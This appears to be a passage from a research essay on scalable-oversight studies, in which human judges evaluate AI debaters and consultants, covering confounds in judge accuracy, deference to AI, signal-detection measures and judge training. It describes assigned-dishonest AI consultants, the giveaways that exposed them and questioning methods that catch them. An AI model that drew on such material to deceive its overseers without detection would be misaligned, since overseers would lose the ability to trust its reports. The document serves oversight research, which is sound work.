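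The rules for selecting questions can create clues to the right answer even when the question writers have no telltale habits. Both QuALITY studies favoured questions with tempting wrong answers, so the less obvious answer may be right unusually often. Michael and colleagues also kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, because a single quotation might settle the others. Judges could learn from these questions to distrust a debater who relies on one decisive quotation, although such an argument can be good elsewhere. Adding questions that hurried readers got right, and some that one quotation settles, would weaken both clues. Researchers could still report accuracy on the hard questions separately.

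Judges in these studies also know that exactly one of the two answers is right, so they can prove one by refuting the other. That doesn't work in real oversight, where an AI system and its critic may both be mistaken. In the "Rx" debate, neither available answer was correct, though this was an accident. Researchers could include a few such items on purpose and let judges reject both answers.

### Clues in the procedure

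Michael and colleagues hid differences in writing time by releasing the two debaters' speeches only after both had submitted them, but this works only in debate. A consultant has no opponent to wait for, so a judge may still notice a long delay after an awkward question. Researchers could release every reply after the same fixed interval, or have judges read finished transcripts.

Finished transcripts can also hint at the correct answer if they include an earlier judge's comments. When Khan and colleagues trained an AI judge on human debates from Michael and colleagues, they removed the human judge's last comment because it often revealed which answer that judge favoured. The human judges' final answers were usually right, so a reader who copied them would have looked skilled.

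Nineteen people who debate one another for months could also learn how a particular colleague writes when defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues hid identities until participants had filled in a feedback form, which asked them to guess who else had taken part. Researchers can use such guesses to check whether judges do better when they recognize a debater.

The length and position of arguments can also become clues. Khan and colleagues' AI judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, so the team rejected any debate argument outside 70 to 150 words. People may not share that preference, but a tight limit also prevents them from learning that one side tends to write more. The team also randomized the position of the answers. Human judges showed little preference for either position when they read debates, but a stronger one when they had to guess without arguments.

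### Habits of one model

The clearest evidence that a model's habits can help judges comes from Michael and colleagues' AI consultancies. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. With 76 sessions in total, chance could easily explain that difference. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges about three times as often as GPT-4 did, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

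Michael and colleagues suggest that judges did well against GPT-4 because it lied badly. A clumsy lie, or a good argument for the other side, was strong evidence that GPT-4 had the wrong answer. An honest consultant gives the judge no such evidence, so the judge may keep doubting it.

The tips that participants shared fit this explanation. One was to ask GPT-4 about the other answer, because it often gave itself away. Another was to ask for the text around a quotation, which could expose any consultant who quoted selectively. But being wary when GPT-4 quoted little, a third tip, would have failed against people, because human consultants used an average of 402 of the 500 characters they could quote per round, compared with 169 for GPT-4. A dishonest person could easily have fooled a judge who had learned to trust consultants who quote a lot.

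Concessions by debaters defending the wrong answer, like those in Khan and colleagues' study, also inflate accuracy because they give the judge the answer. Suppose dishonest debaters concede in 10% of debates, and judges are right in all of those and in 80% of the others. Measured accuracy will be 82%, but the same judges will score 80% with a model that never concedes. The gap grows as concessions become more common.

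The team reduced the problem by rewriting prompts and by using the most tempting wrong answer, which a model can defend more plausibly. But choosing wrong answers this way may make the less obvious answer right too often. Researchers can instead have someone who doesn't know the verdicts mark every concession, then report accuracy with and without the debates that contain one.

Judges' gains that depend on a model's habits may not last, even if the model stays the same. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments for each turn, this helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had left the models poor at defending wrong answers, so their deceptive arguments had more room to improve. The judge in this experiment was an AI model, but the same kind of selection could also remove a giveaway that human judges rely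 on.

Developers also replace models quickly. Khan and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4-Turbo less than a week after their human experiments began. A new model may share some habits with older ones, especially those from the same developer. But if a study takes a year, as Michael and colleagues' did, its judges may have learned the habits of a model that few people still use.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that the outputs of AI systems may be more alike than those of different people, because the systems may share weights, data and training methods. A giveaway that works on one copy of a model will therefore tend to work on every copy. Judges can learn it quickly, particularly with feedback after each item, and then suddenly lose its benefit on all copies when the developer releases an update.

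A model that is good at deception might have no such giveaways. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended to be honest, and that debate might not work with deceptive ones. Michael and colleagues warn that using only models trained to be helpful and honest would weaken the dishonest debaters. Studies can reduce the problem by using several models, adding skilled human experts, and holding back at least one model until the end.

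### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

Judges can also seem skilled because they know some answers and trust the AI on the rest. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that good questioning, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, had helped.

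Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias*. On the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the benefit, we might expect longer conversations to have led to right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues propose that people may often have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

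This strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating an argument. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m* on any question, the pair's accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)m,$$

which exceeds the model's own accuracy by *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.7, the pair scores 79%, nine points more than the model. If the model improves to 95%, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points. It disappears if the model already knows everything the person knows.

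The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions may lead to both long conversations and mistakes even if the questioning helps. On the QuALITY questions in the same data, right and wrong answers followed conversations of almost equal length, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that deference doesn't explain the benefit there.

They then ran two experiments in subjects that few participants knew: medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions while chatting with a language model. Participants knew the model was right most of the time, and their instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues had thought useful. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly,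 so a participant who always accepted its answers would have scored 75%.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no reliable benefit overall. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) still got it right. By the same calculation, participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant hadn't caught it in an error. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined useful pieces of information, or both. This is closer to oversight skill, but it may still depend on how the model behaves,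 since looking for contradictions won't expose a false account that is consistent.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether each participant's strategy would work on other questions. They had GPT-3.5 imitate the participant's conversation on 72 new questions. The model normally got 75% of these right, and no strategy raised its accuracy by the ten percentage points needed for a bonus. The best reached 84.9%, apparently because that participant's long exchanges prompted the model to reconsider its answers. A useful strategy could have failed this test if GPT-3.5 imitated it badly.

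In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. Those with suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so neither group did better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. Ten people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%.

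After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. More experience checking an AI's answers could therefore make judges more confident without making them better at finding errors. In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern only the simple protocols they tested and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

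A learning curve could be misleading when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who starts at 55% and learns only to trust it will reach 75%, an apparent gain of 20 points. The same judge would score 50% in a consultancy study where half the consultants are dishonest. Researchers should report the accuracy a judge would have reached by always agreeing with the AI, along with judges' actual accuracy on the items where the AI was wrong. They can also change how often the AI is right in the final block of items.

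### Tests of transfer

A transfer test removes something judges may have relied on and measures how much of their gain remains. Each test needs fresh judges as well as practiced ones, because the new conditions may be harder or easier for everyone.

Testing judges on a dataset from a different source removes any advantage from knowing the old writers and selection rules. Another batch of questions from QuALITY would contain the same clues. If practice on science fiction still helps judges with questions about chemistry, knowledge of QuALITY can't be the reason. A gain that disappears is harder to interpret, because judges may have become better at weighing arguments about stories but not about other subjects.

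Switching judges to a new debater model removes the benefit of knowing the old one's habits. Khan and colleagues came close to testing judges this way in January 2024, after their main experiment, when human judges made 519 judgments of experts based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Judges' accuracy in debates was lower than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4 models. They may have lost the benefit of knowing GPT-4's habits. But the new debaters were also less capable, so the honest ones may have argued worse, and without new judges for comparison, the results can't separate the two explanations.

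Repeating the no-argument baseline late in the study shows whether judges have learned to guess from the questions alone. Khan and colleagues ran this baseline once, two months after their human experiments began, and judges scored 60%. If they would have scored 50% at the start, they had learned something about the questions, but there is no earlier run to compare. Michael and colleagues' data offer a partial substitute because judges stated a probability before each debate. An analyst could check whether these probabilities moved towards the right answers over the months.

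Subtracting a rise in the baseline from a rise in debate accuracy can overstate how much of the gain came from better guessing. Suppose the arguments lead judges to the right answer in 70% of debates, and judges guess in the other 30%. If their guessing improves from 50% to 60%, the baseline rises ten points, but debate accuracy rises only three, from 85% to 88%.

The most direct test uses items on which a suspected clue points to the wrong answer. For example, to test whether judges have learned to distrust consultants who quote little, researchers can prepare transcripts in which honest consultants quote little and dishonest ones quote a lot. Such items may be harder for everyone, so researchers again need a comparison with fresh judges. These invented figures illustrate the possible results.

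| Judges | Usual items | Items with the clue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 75% | 70% |
| Practiced, better at weighing arguments | 85% | 80% |
| Practiced, reliant on the clue | 85% | 60% |

Practiced judges in the second and third rows score the same on the usual items. On the reversed items, better judgment still raises scores by ten points, while relying on the clue lowers them by ten. Researchers should use only a few reversed items and withhold feedback on them, or judges will learn that the clue has stopped working. This test can find only clues that someone has thought of, but a new model or dataset can also expose clues that nobody suspected.

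### What a smaller gain supports

Suppose researchers give fresh and practiced judges the same questions, half with the model the practiced judges know and half with a new one. They mix the two models in random order within the same week, so that tiredness affects the results for both equally, and they don't tell the judges the correct answers.

| Debater model | Fresh judges | Practiced judges | Gain from practice |
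|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 72% | 84% | 12 points |
| New | 70% | 74% | 4 points |

The practiced judges score ten points lower with the new model, and the fresh judges score two points lower. The new model is therefore slightly harder to judge, which accounts for two of the ten points. The other eight are a gain from practice that didn't transfer to the new model.

The researchers need enough judgments to claim even this. With 250 independent judgments for each of the four percentages, the gain is 12 points (±7) with the old model and 4 points (±8) with the new one. The drop from 12 to 4 points has a margin of error of about 11 points. These results would show that practice helped with the old model, but not whether any of the gain transferred to the new one or whether the gain shrank. The researchers would need about 900 judgments for each percentage to have an 80% chance of detecting an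 eight-point drop, and about 2,000 from each group to have the same chance of detecting a four-point gain with the new model.

If the study is large enough, the researchers can claim that practice with the old model raised accuracy by 12 points with that model and by 4 points with one new model. They can't yet attribute the 4-point gain to oversight skill, because the practiced judges may also have known more about the people who wrote the dataset's questions or been more familiar with the rules. Testing with both a new model and a new dataset would rule out knowledge of the writers, and longer onboarding for the fresh judges would reduce the difference in familiarity. The researchers would also need to test more than one new model, because the gain could vary between models.

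The other eight points may still be useful to people who supervise the old model every day, if its habits reveal errors in that work. Any report that counts them should name the exact model version, because the gain may disappear when the developer updates the model.

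## Teaching judges to recognize misleading arguments

Judges who learn only from practice pick up some habits that stop helping when the model changes. Researchers could instead teach judges directly how people get misled, which might still help with new models and questions. This training has to address the mistakes judges actually make, and in consultancy most of these don't come from believing an obviously bad argument.

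### Evidence that never comes up

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges in Michael and colleagues' study 40% of the time. The researchers read the roughly 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of roughly a hundred wrong consultancy judgments. The judge had gone along with a dishonest consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14% of those judgments.

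Most of these judges had seen real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, so choosing it was reasonable rather than gullible. A lesson in spotting weak arguments wouldn't have helped them much, because the evidence they needed was elsewhere in the story.

Asking a consultant for contrary evidence is hard because the judge can't tell whether any exists. Khan and colleagues point out that an honest consultant may show none because there is none, while a dishonest one may be hiding it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study agreed that this uncertainty made consultancies feel considerably harder to judge than debates.

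A small calculation shows what a question has to achieve. Suppose that when a judge asks for contrary evidence, an honest consultant has nothing damaging to show 90% of the time, and a dishonest consultant avoids showing anything damaging with probability *w*. If the judge started from even odds and sees nothing damaging, the probability that the consultant is honest is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + w}.$$

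If *w* is 80%, finding no damaging evidence should leave the judge only 53% confident in the consultant, so the question was nearly useless. If a better question lowers *w* to 30%, the same result justifies 75% confidence. Judges therefore need questions that an honest consultant can answer easily and a dishonest one can't.

### Questions that judges worked out for themselves

During feedback sessions, the participants in Michael and colleagues' study collected advice on how to question consultants. Some of it concerned giveaways specific to GPT-4, but three methods don't depend on which model is the consultant.

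Judges can ask for the text around a quotation, which proved useful in the debate about "The Cool War". The debater for the wrong answer had quoted two short lines from Pashkov's meeting with the Cubans, and the judge asked for everything between them. The debater quoted something else, so the judge asked again. Part of the missing text eventually appeared in the debate, and it showed Pashkov slipping the Cubans' invoice into his pocket. This supported the opponent's claim that he had taken it to frame them.

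Judges can also ask a consultant for evidence against the other answer. Participants found that asking for evidence in favour of that answer might not work, because the consultant can easily reply that there isn't any. A consultant who has to disprove the other answer must make a claim about it, which the judge can check.

Judges can also suggest a rival explanation to the consultant. In the consultancy about the same story, the judge knew that Pashkov had pocketed the invoice but not that he had planted it later. The judge could have suggested that Pashkov took the invoice to incriminate the Cubans, and asked the consultant to quote the next passage that mentions the invoice. Participants thought that a specific rival explanation made both honest and dishonest consultants search harder for evidence against it, which created more chances to expose lies.

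They also suggested choosing passages by position, such as one from the beginning of the story and one from the end, or at random. A random choice is unlikely to find the decisive passage, because the stories averaged 27,700 characters and a consultant could quote only 500 per round, less than 2% of the average story. A judge who has some idea of what to look for will do much better. Random requests can still help, because a consultant who has to explain a passage that someone else chose may contradict an earlier claim.

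When none of this works, participants advised judges to consider stopping with low confidence. The consultancy judge in "The Cool War" did this and lost far fewer points than they would have with 95% confidence in the wrong answer.

These methods are sensible, but they came from discussions of sessions that had gone wrong, and Michael and colleagues did not test them in a trial. The judges who used them may have been more careful to begin with. Recchia and colleagues also gave all their participants advice on questioning, so their experiment can't show whether it helped.

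Khan and colleagues came closest to a test when they ran consultancy in two forms. In one, the human judge questioned the consultant. In the other, GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, asked the questions and the human judge only read the finished transcript. They found no significant difference between the two. People with no special training in questioning were evidently not much better at it than the model, but the study does not show whether training would improve them.

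### Better judgment or more suspicion

A judge who has just had a lesson on misleading arguments will probably call more answers misleading. She will then catch more of the bad answers even if she hasn't become any better at telling them from good ones. Researchers therefore need to measure sensitivity, which is how well a judge distinguishes sound answers from misleading ones, separately from response bias, which is how readily she calls an answer misleading.

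Researchers usually measure them with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone from noise. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how misleading it is. These impressions vary, but misleading answers produce stronger ones on average. The judge rejects an answer when the impression passes some threshold.

Let *H* be the share of misleading answers that the judge catches and *F* the share of sound answers that the judge wrongly rejects. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, then

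$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first quantity, *d′*, measures sensitivity as the distance between the two averages, and is zero for a judge who can't tell the answers apart. The second, *c*, measures response bias by the position of the threshold. A positive value means that the judge leans towards accepting answers, and a negative one means that the judge leans towards rejecting them.

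Suppose that before training, a group of judges catches 60% of misleading answers and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. After training, the group catches 75% of misleading answers but wrongly rejects 35% of sound ones, so the higher catch rate alone doesn't show that the training succeeded.

| | Misleading answers caught | Sound answers rejected | Accuracy, half misleading | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
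| Before training | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After training | 75% | 35% | 70% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

The judges became more suspicious, but their sensitivity fell very slightly. The researchers could probably have got the same result much faster by telling them to reject more answers.

More suspicion can still be useful, depending on how common misleading answers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose these judges reviewed 1,000 real answers, 50 of them misleading. After training, they would catch seven or eight more of the 50 but wrongly reject about 142 more of the 950 sound ones, which is about 19 extra false alarms for every extra catch. The added suspicion is worthwhile if missing a misleading answer is at least 19 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, as it might be when the answer is a command that could delete a company's data. For ordinary questions, it would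 make the judges slower and less useful, and their accuracy would fall from 79% to about 66%.

Published results allow a rough version of the same calculation for real judges. Michael and colleagues' judges caught 60% of dishonest human consultants and were right in 74% of human consultancies overall. If the consultants' sides were evenly split, the judges must have wrongly rejected about 12% of the honest ones. Rahman and colleagues' report on COVID-19 claims gives similar figures for GPT-4o.

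| Consultants | Misleading answers caught | Sound answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Michael and colleagues | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | 87% | 26% | 1.77 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues | 37% | 16% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The first two values of *d′* each have a margin of error of about 0.6, so judges may have been no better at telling honest from dishonest consultants with GPT-4 than with humans. The difference in *c* is harder to attribute to chance. Mostly the same judges tended to believe human consultants and disbelieve GPT-4. They may have expected less of an AI, or GPT-4 may have argued so poorly, with so few quotations, that it looked suspicious even when it was right. Response bias depends on the consultant as well as the judge, so teaching judges to be more suspicious could correct their bias with one consultant and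 worsen it with another.

Like a warning, more questioning can make judges more doubtful of honest and misleading arguments alike. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges up to six rounds of consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, and accuracy improved because the decline was faster for the dishonest ones. If human judges react in the same way, researchers studying questioning methods could easily mistake a general increase in doubt for skill.

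Response bias matters less in debate because a judge who rejects one answer has to accept the other, so general suspicion does not favour either side. Researchers should instead check whether training makes judges favour one position, such as speaking last.

### Training people to detect lies

Psychologists have tried for decades to teach people to detect lies. Untrained people averaged about 54% accuracy across more than 200 studies in which guessing would give 50%.

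*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained groups with control groups. On average, training improved accuracy at detecting deception by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Eight of the studies were unpublished, which reduces the risk that this result reflects only successful training.

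Eleven of the studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. Training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, but accuracy on truths by only 0.06. This is better than the result in the worked example, where judges raised one more false alarm for every extra lie they caught. Because people caught more lies without rejecting more truths, their sensitivity must have risen. They also became somewhat readier to call a statement a lie, since otherwise some of the improvement would have shown up as fewer false alarms. However, the averages could hide differences between studies. Some courses may have taught people to recognize truths as well, while others made them distrust everyone.

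Training also seems to improve only the kind of judgment it covers. When it taught people the signs of truthfulness rather than the signs of deception, only their accuracy on truths increased. A course made up entirely of misleading arguments would therefore leave judges untrained in recognizing honest ones. Judges also need to see how honest consultants respond to difficult questions, including when those consultants have chosen poor quotations.

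Hauch and colleagues also found that training had larger effects when it taught people cues in the content of what someone said. Training based on body language, tone of voice or feedback had only small effects. This is mildly encouraging for debate and consultancy, where judges usually have only text, but less so for studies that rely on revealing the correct answer after each judgment. However, consultants who can quote from a story give judges quite different material to learn from than the liars in these experiments did, so the finding about feedback may not carry over.

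Another review, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), considers two explanations for people's poor performance, that they rely on the wrong cues and that liars give off few valid ones. Across 153 samples, people's judgments that someone was deceptive correlated strongly with an impression that the person was incompetent (a correlation of 0.59).

An honest expert who argues badly could easily seem dishonest. Michael and colleagues found signs of a related problem. Judges had based their decisions on superficial behaviour in 13% of the wrongly judged debates and 8% of the wrongly judged consultancies. Training could warn judges not to treat clumsy arguments as a sign of dishonesty.

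The two explanations call for different training. If judges look at the wrong cues, researchers can teach them the right ones. If there are few valid cues, a list won't help much, and it would be better to make honest and dishonest experts behave more differently. A judge in consultancy can do this by asking a question that only an honest consultant can answer well, while people watching a recording of a possible liar can't. This is a reason to spend more of the training on questioning than on warning signs.

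### Learning that "Chicago" is suspicious

Written text is a closer comparison than recorded lies. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether short tutorials could teach people to recognize fake hotel reviews. The study used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from a travel site, and the other half came from paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels and had to imagine their visits.

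A simple machine-learning model that gave each word a weight could tell genuine reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy. The word "Chicago" made the model more likely to label a review fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. The researchers built tutorials from patterns like this. One version listed general guidelines, such as that genuine reviews contain more detail about the layout of rooms and fake ones contain more superlatives. In others, people judged each of ten reviews and then saw the correct answer, with the model's most important words highlighted. Another version combined guidelines and examples.

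In the first experiment, 480 people were randomly split into six groups of 80. Five groups each received a different kind of tutorial, and a control group received none. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. All five tutorial groups did better than the control group, but reached only about 60% accuracy. The difference was statistically reliable for just two of them, the group given guidelines alone and the group given ten randomly chosen examples. The more sophisticated methods of choosing examples did no better than random choice.

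Participants' opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how well they worked, so researchers testing judge training shouldn't rely on asking whether it helped. Of those who had a tutorial, 74% called it useful. The tutorial that combined guidelines and examples was the most popular, with 90% approval, but its advantage over no training was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

A smaller study, in which 16 graduate students explained their decisions aloud, suggests why people gained so little. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven resorted to memorizing words or matching patterns. One recited that "husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted particular words, and many invented reasons to make the words easier to remember. One participant developed a theory about review length that the tutorial had never mentioned.

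Someone who has memorized "Chicago" has learned a cue that works on these reviews because of how the researchers collected them. It could mislead them about reviews of a New York hotel, where a comparison with Chicago might be a sign of a real traveller. A person who understands that imagined experiences lack specific detail can apply that idea in any city. Lai and colleagues conclude that tutorials need to explain why a feature matters, and suggest having people propose their own explanations and check them against the model.

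Help during judging had a larger effect than the tutorial. In a second experiment, another 480 people took the most popular tutorial, and most of them then got some form of help while judging. When the words important to the model were highlighted in green for genuine and red for fake, accuracy rose to around 70%. Highlighting the same words in a single colour, which didn't show whether each one suggested genuine or fake, produced no reliable improvement. This shows that coloured highlights are a good aid, but it doesn't mean people had become better judges. An oversight study that gives trained judges an on-screen checklist should also test them without it, unless real overseers will have it too.

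Lai and colleagues measured skill by accuracy alone, which leaves some doubt even about the modest gain in the first experiment. Suppose a very trusting reader catches 23% of fake reviews and wrongly rejects 11% of genuine ones, for an accuracy of 56%. If a tutorial only persuades her that fakes are as common as genuine reviews, and she moves her threshold to the middle, she will catch 60% of fakes, wrongly reject 40% of genuine reviews, and be right 60% of the time. Her *d′* is 0.5 in both cases, so the change in bias alone raises her accuracy, whereas in the earlier example a change in bias left accuracy flat. Researchers need both error rates to distinguish a change in skill from a change in bias.

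### What carries over to arguments

These studies show that brief training can help people a little, and that trainees often learn surface features. They don't show how much similar training would help someone judge a debate, because recognizing a lie, a fake review or a machine-written text is a different task from recognizing a wrong argument.

Lie detection can show whether speakers believe what they say, but a judge needs to know which answer is right. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrongly judged human debates, the debater with the right answer had said something false and been exposed. In at least one debate, the debater defending the right answer lied deliberately because it seemed the best way to win. A judge who detected that lie and punished it would have chosen the wrong answer. An AI system can also be sincerely mistaken, or can repeat an error from its training,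 and in that case there is no lie to detect.

The fake reviewers each wrote one text, had no stake in any particular claim, and weren't trying to defeat a sceptical reader who could question them. Consultants respond to a judge's doubts and can adapt when the judge starts looking for a particular feature. A list of features typical of misleading text may therefore go out of date faster in consultancy than in hotel reviews, particularly if developers train the model on judges' verdicts.

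Spotting machine-written text is even less like recognizing misleading arguments. The people who trained to recognize GPT-3's writing were looking for signs of who wrote a passage. When both debaters are copies of one AI model, every argument is machine-written, so knowing this doesn't help the judge decide which debater is right.

A course could teach judges to read an expert's quotations first, decide what they support, and only then read the expert's argument, though the evidence on arguments themselves is thin. Khan and colleagues compared AI judges who saw only the experts' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made experts with wrong answers more persuasive. People may not respond the same way, but of the 16 human judges (out of 21) who answered a survey,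 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

This habit also has limits, because most of the misled consultancy judges lacked a decisive quotation, and reading the available ones more carefully wouldn't have supplied one. Careful reading would probably help more in debate. Khan and colleagues found that the judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25% of wrong judgments in debate. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of wrong judgments.

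The questioning methods seem most likely to carry over, because they address the most common error in both studies of consultancy and rely on how evidence works, not on how a particular liar writes. For example, an overseer reviewing an AI agent's report on a failed software test could ask for the log lines around the ones it quoted, or suggest another cause and ask what rules it out. But this prediction is based on the nature of the task, and researchers still have to test whether judges who learn the methods do better.

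### A training module and its control group

A trial could randomly assign novice judges to two groups that each spend two hours training on the same materials before taking the same test. Only the trained group, not the control group, would learn the three questioning methods.

Both groups start with two finished consultancies about the same question, one with an honest consultant and one with a dishonest one. They learn that each consultant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and afterwards they see the passages that the dishonest consultant left out. Both groups need this warning about dishonesty, because otherwise the trained judges might do better or worse simply from being more suspicious.

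The trained group then practices the methods on transcripts that stop before the judge's next turn. Judges write a question that asks for surrounding text, demands evidence against the other answer, or proposes a rival account. They also explain how an honest consultant could reply and what a dishonest one would find hard to answer, so that they learn the reason for each question instead of memorizing its wording. The control group reads the same transcripts and summarizes the evidence for each answer.

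Everyone then judges six live practice consultancies, with the consultant's side chosen at random each time. After each one, they see the correct answer and the passage in the story that best supports it. The trained judges practice their methods with both honest and dishonest consultants, which they need to do to learn what a good reply looks like.

In the test, each judge handles 16 new consultancies, each about a different story, without learning the answers. Every session lasts four rounds and has the same limits on length and quotations. If judges could continue as long as they liked, the trained group might do better by asking more questions and seeing more of the story, rather than by asking better questions. The consultants should include a model that neither group encountered in training, so that the gain can't come from knowing one model's giveaways. Any human consultants shouldn't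 know which group a judge belongs to.

The main result should be the difference in *d′*, reported alongside the two error rates. These invented figures show how to read the possible outcomes.

| Group | Misleading answers caught | Sound answers rejected | *d′* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | Starting point for comparison |
| Trained | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | Better at catching misleading answers at no cost to sound ones |
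| Trained | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | Better at recognizing sound answers |
| Trained | 75% | 28% | 1.26 | Some gain in discernment, along with more suspicion |
| Trained | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | More suspicion only |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in *d′* between the first two rows, researchers need about 670 independent judgments per group, half of them on misleading answers. If each judge makes 16 judgments, each group needs at least 42 judges, and more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be alike. A study that counted only misleading answers would need about 150 judgments per group to detect the same rise from 60% to 75%, but it would also count the last row as a success.

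The researchers should also measure whether the methods work as intended. Before the test, someone who has read each story marks the passage that would settle the question. The researchers then count how often judges get dishonest consultants to reveal that passage. If trained judges obtain it in half of their sessions with dishonest consultants and control judges in a third, the questions are working. If the trained judges' verdicts are still no better, they are finding the evidence without recognizing its importance, and the course should spend more time on how to weigh it.

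Finally, both groups can judge eight finished consultancies in which someone else asked the questions. Trained judges cannot use their methods there, so any advantage must come from reading the evidence more carefully. If they did better only in live sessions, that would show the course had taught them to ask better questions and would be of little use to overseers who only read transcripts.

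## Judges who use several protocols: order and carryover

Most oversight studies compare at least two protocols, so researchers have to decide whether each judge uses one of them or all of them. If each judge uses all of them, differences between people largely cancel out, but the results become open to carryover, in which what judges learn under one protocol changes their results under another. For example, a judge who has learned to ask a consultant for the text around a quotation will probably ask for it in her next debate too.

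### One protocol per judge, or all of them

In a between-subjects design, each judge works under a single protocol. Carro and colleagues chose this design, with one debate per person, to avoid contamination from earlier debates. The drawback is that each protocol then has different judges, and in this study the debate and consultancy groups started ten points apart. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. At those sizes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

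In a within-subjects design, each judge works under every protocol, as Khan and colleagues' judges did. A judge's skill then raises or lowers the scores of all the protocols together, so the comparison depends much less on who was in which group. Greenwald (1976) points out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that comparing two treatments this way may take fewer than half as many people as using a separate group for each.

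The saving can be larger when each judge does many items. Suppose 20 judges make 40 judgments each, with accuracy around 75% and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same judge. If ten judges use debate and ten use consultancy, the estimated accuracy gap between the protocols has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If all 20 divide their judgments evenly between the protocols, the margin is about 6 points. Matching that margin with one protocol per judge would take about 62 judges making 40 judgments each, or roughly 840 making one each.

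This calculation assumes that a judge who is better than average in debate is better by the same amount in consultancy. In medical trials, some patients respond to one treatment and not the other. Senn and Hildebrand say in *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual* that this problem has received little attention. If judges vary in the same way, the within-subjects design saves less.

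Greenwald also rejects treating between-subjects results as the standard that other results have to meet. Someone who sees only one treatment still sees it in a context, and the best design has a context that resembles the situation the researchers care about. Newspaper readers, for example, meet trustworthy and untrustworthy sources side by side, so a study of persuasion may be more realistic if each person sees both. Judges who have used only debate are the best stand-ins for overseers who will use nothing else. If an organization plans to use consultancy for routine questions and debate for disputed ones, its overseers will carry lessons from one to the other, and a study should include that carryover.

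### Practice, fatigue and carryover

Some textbooks, including Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Carryover Effects and Counterbalancing* (2015), treat practice and fatigue as kinds of carryover. This section treats them separately because researchers can cancel practice and fatigue more easily than other carryover. General practice is improvement from judging items under any protocol, for example by getting used to the interface. Fatigue is a decline from working under any protocol. Carryover here means an effect that depends on which protocol the judge used before.

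Experience with debate could plausibly help judges in consultancy more than experience with consultancy helps them in debate. A judge who has watched opponents expose selective quotations knows what a lone consultant might be hiding and can ask for it. A judge who starts with consultancy also learns to ask for missing evidence, but needs to do so less in debate, where an opponent is already looking for it.

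Carryover can also do harm. In debates between capable opponents, judges may learn that a claim nobody rebuts is probably true. In consultancy there is no opponent to rebut anything, so a judge who still relies on that rule will accept too many claims.

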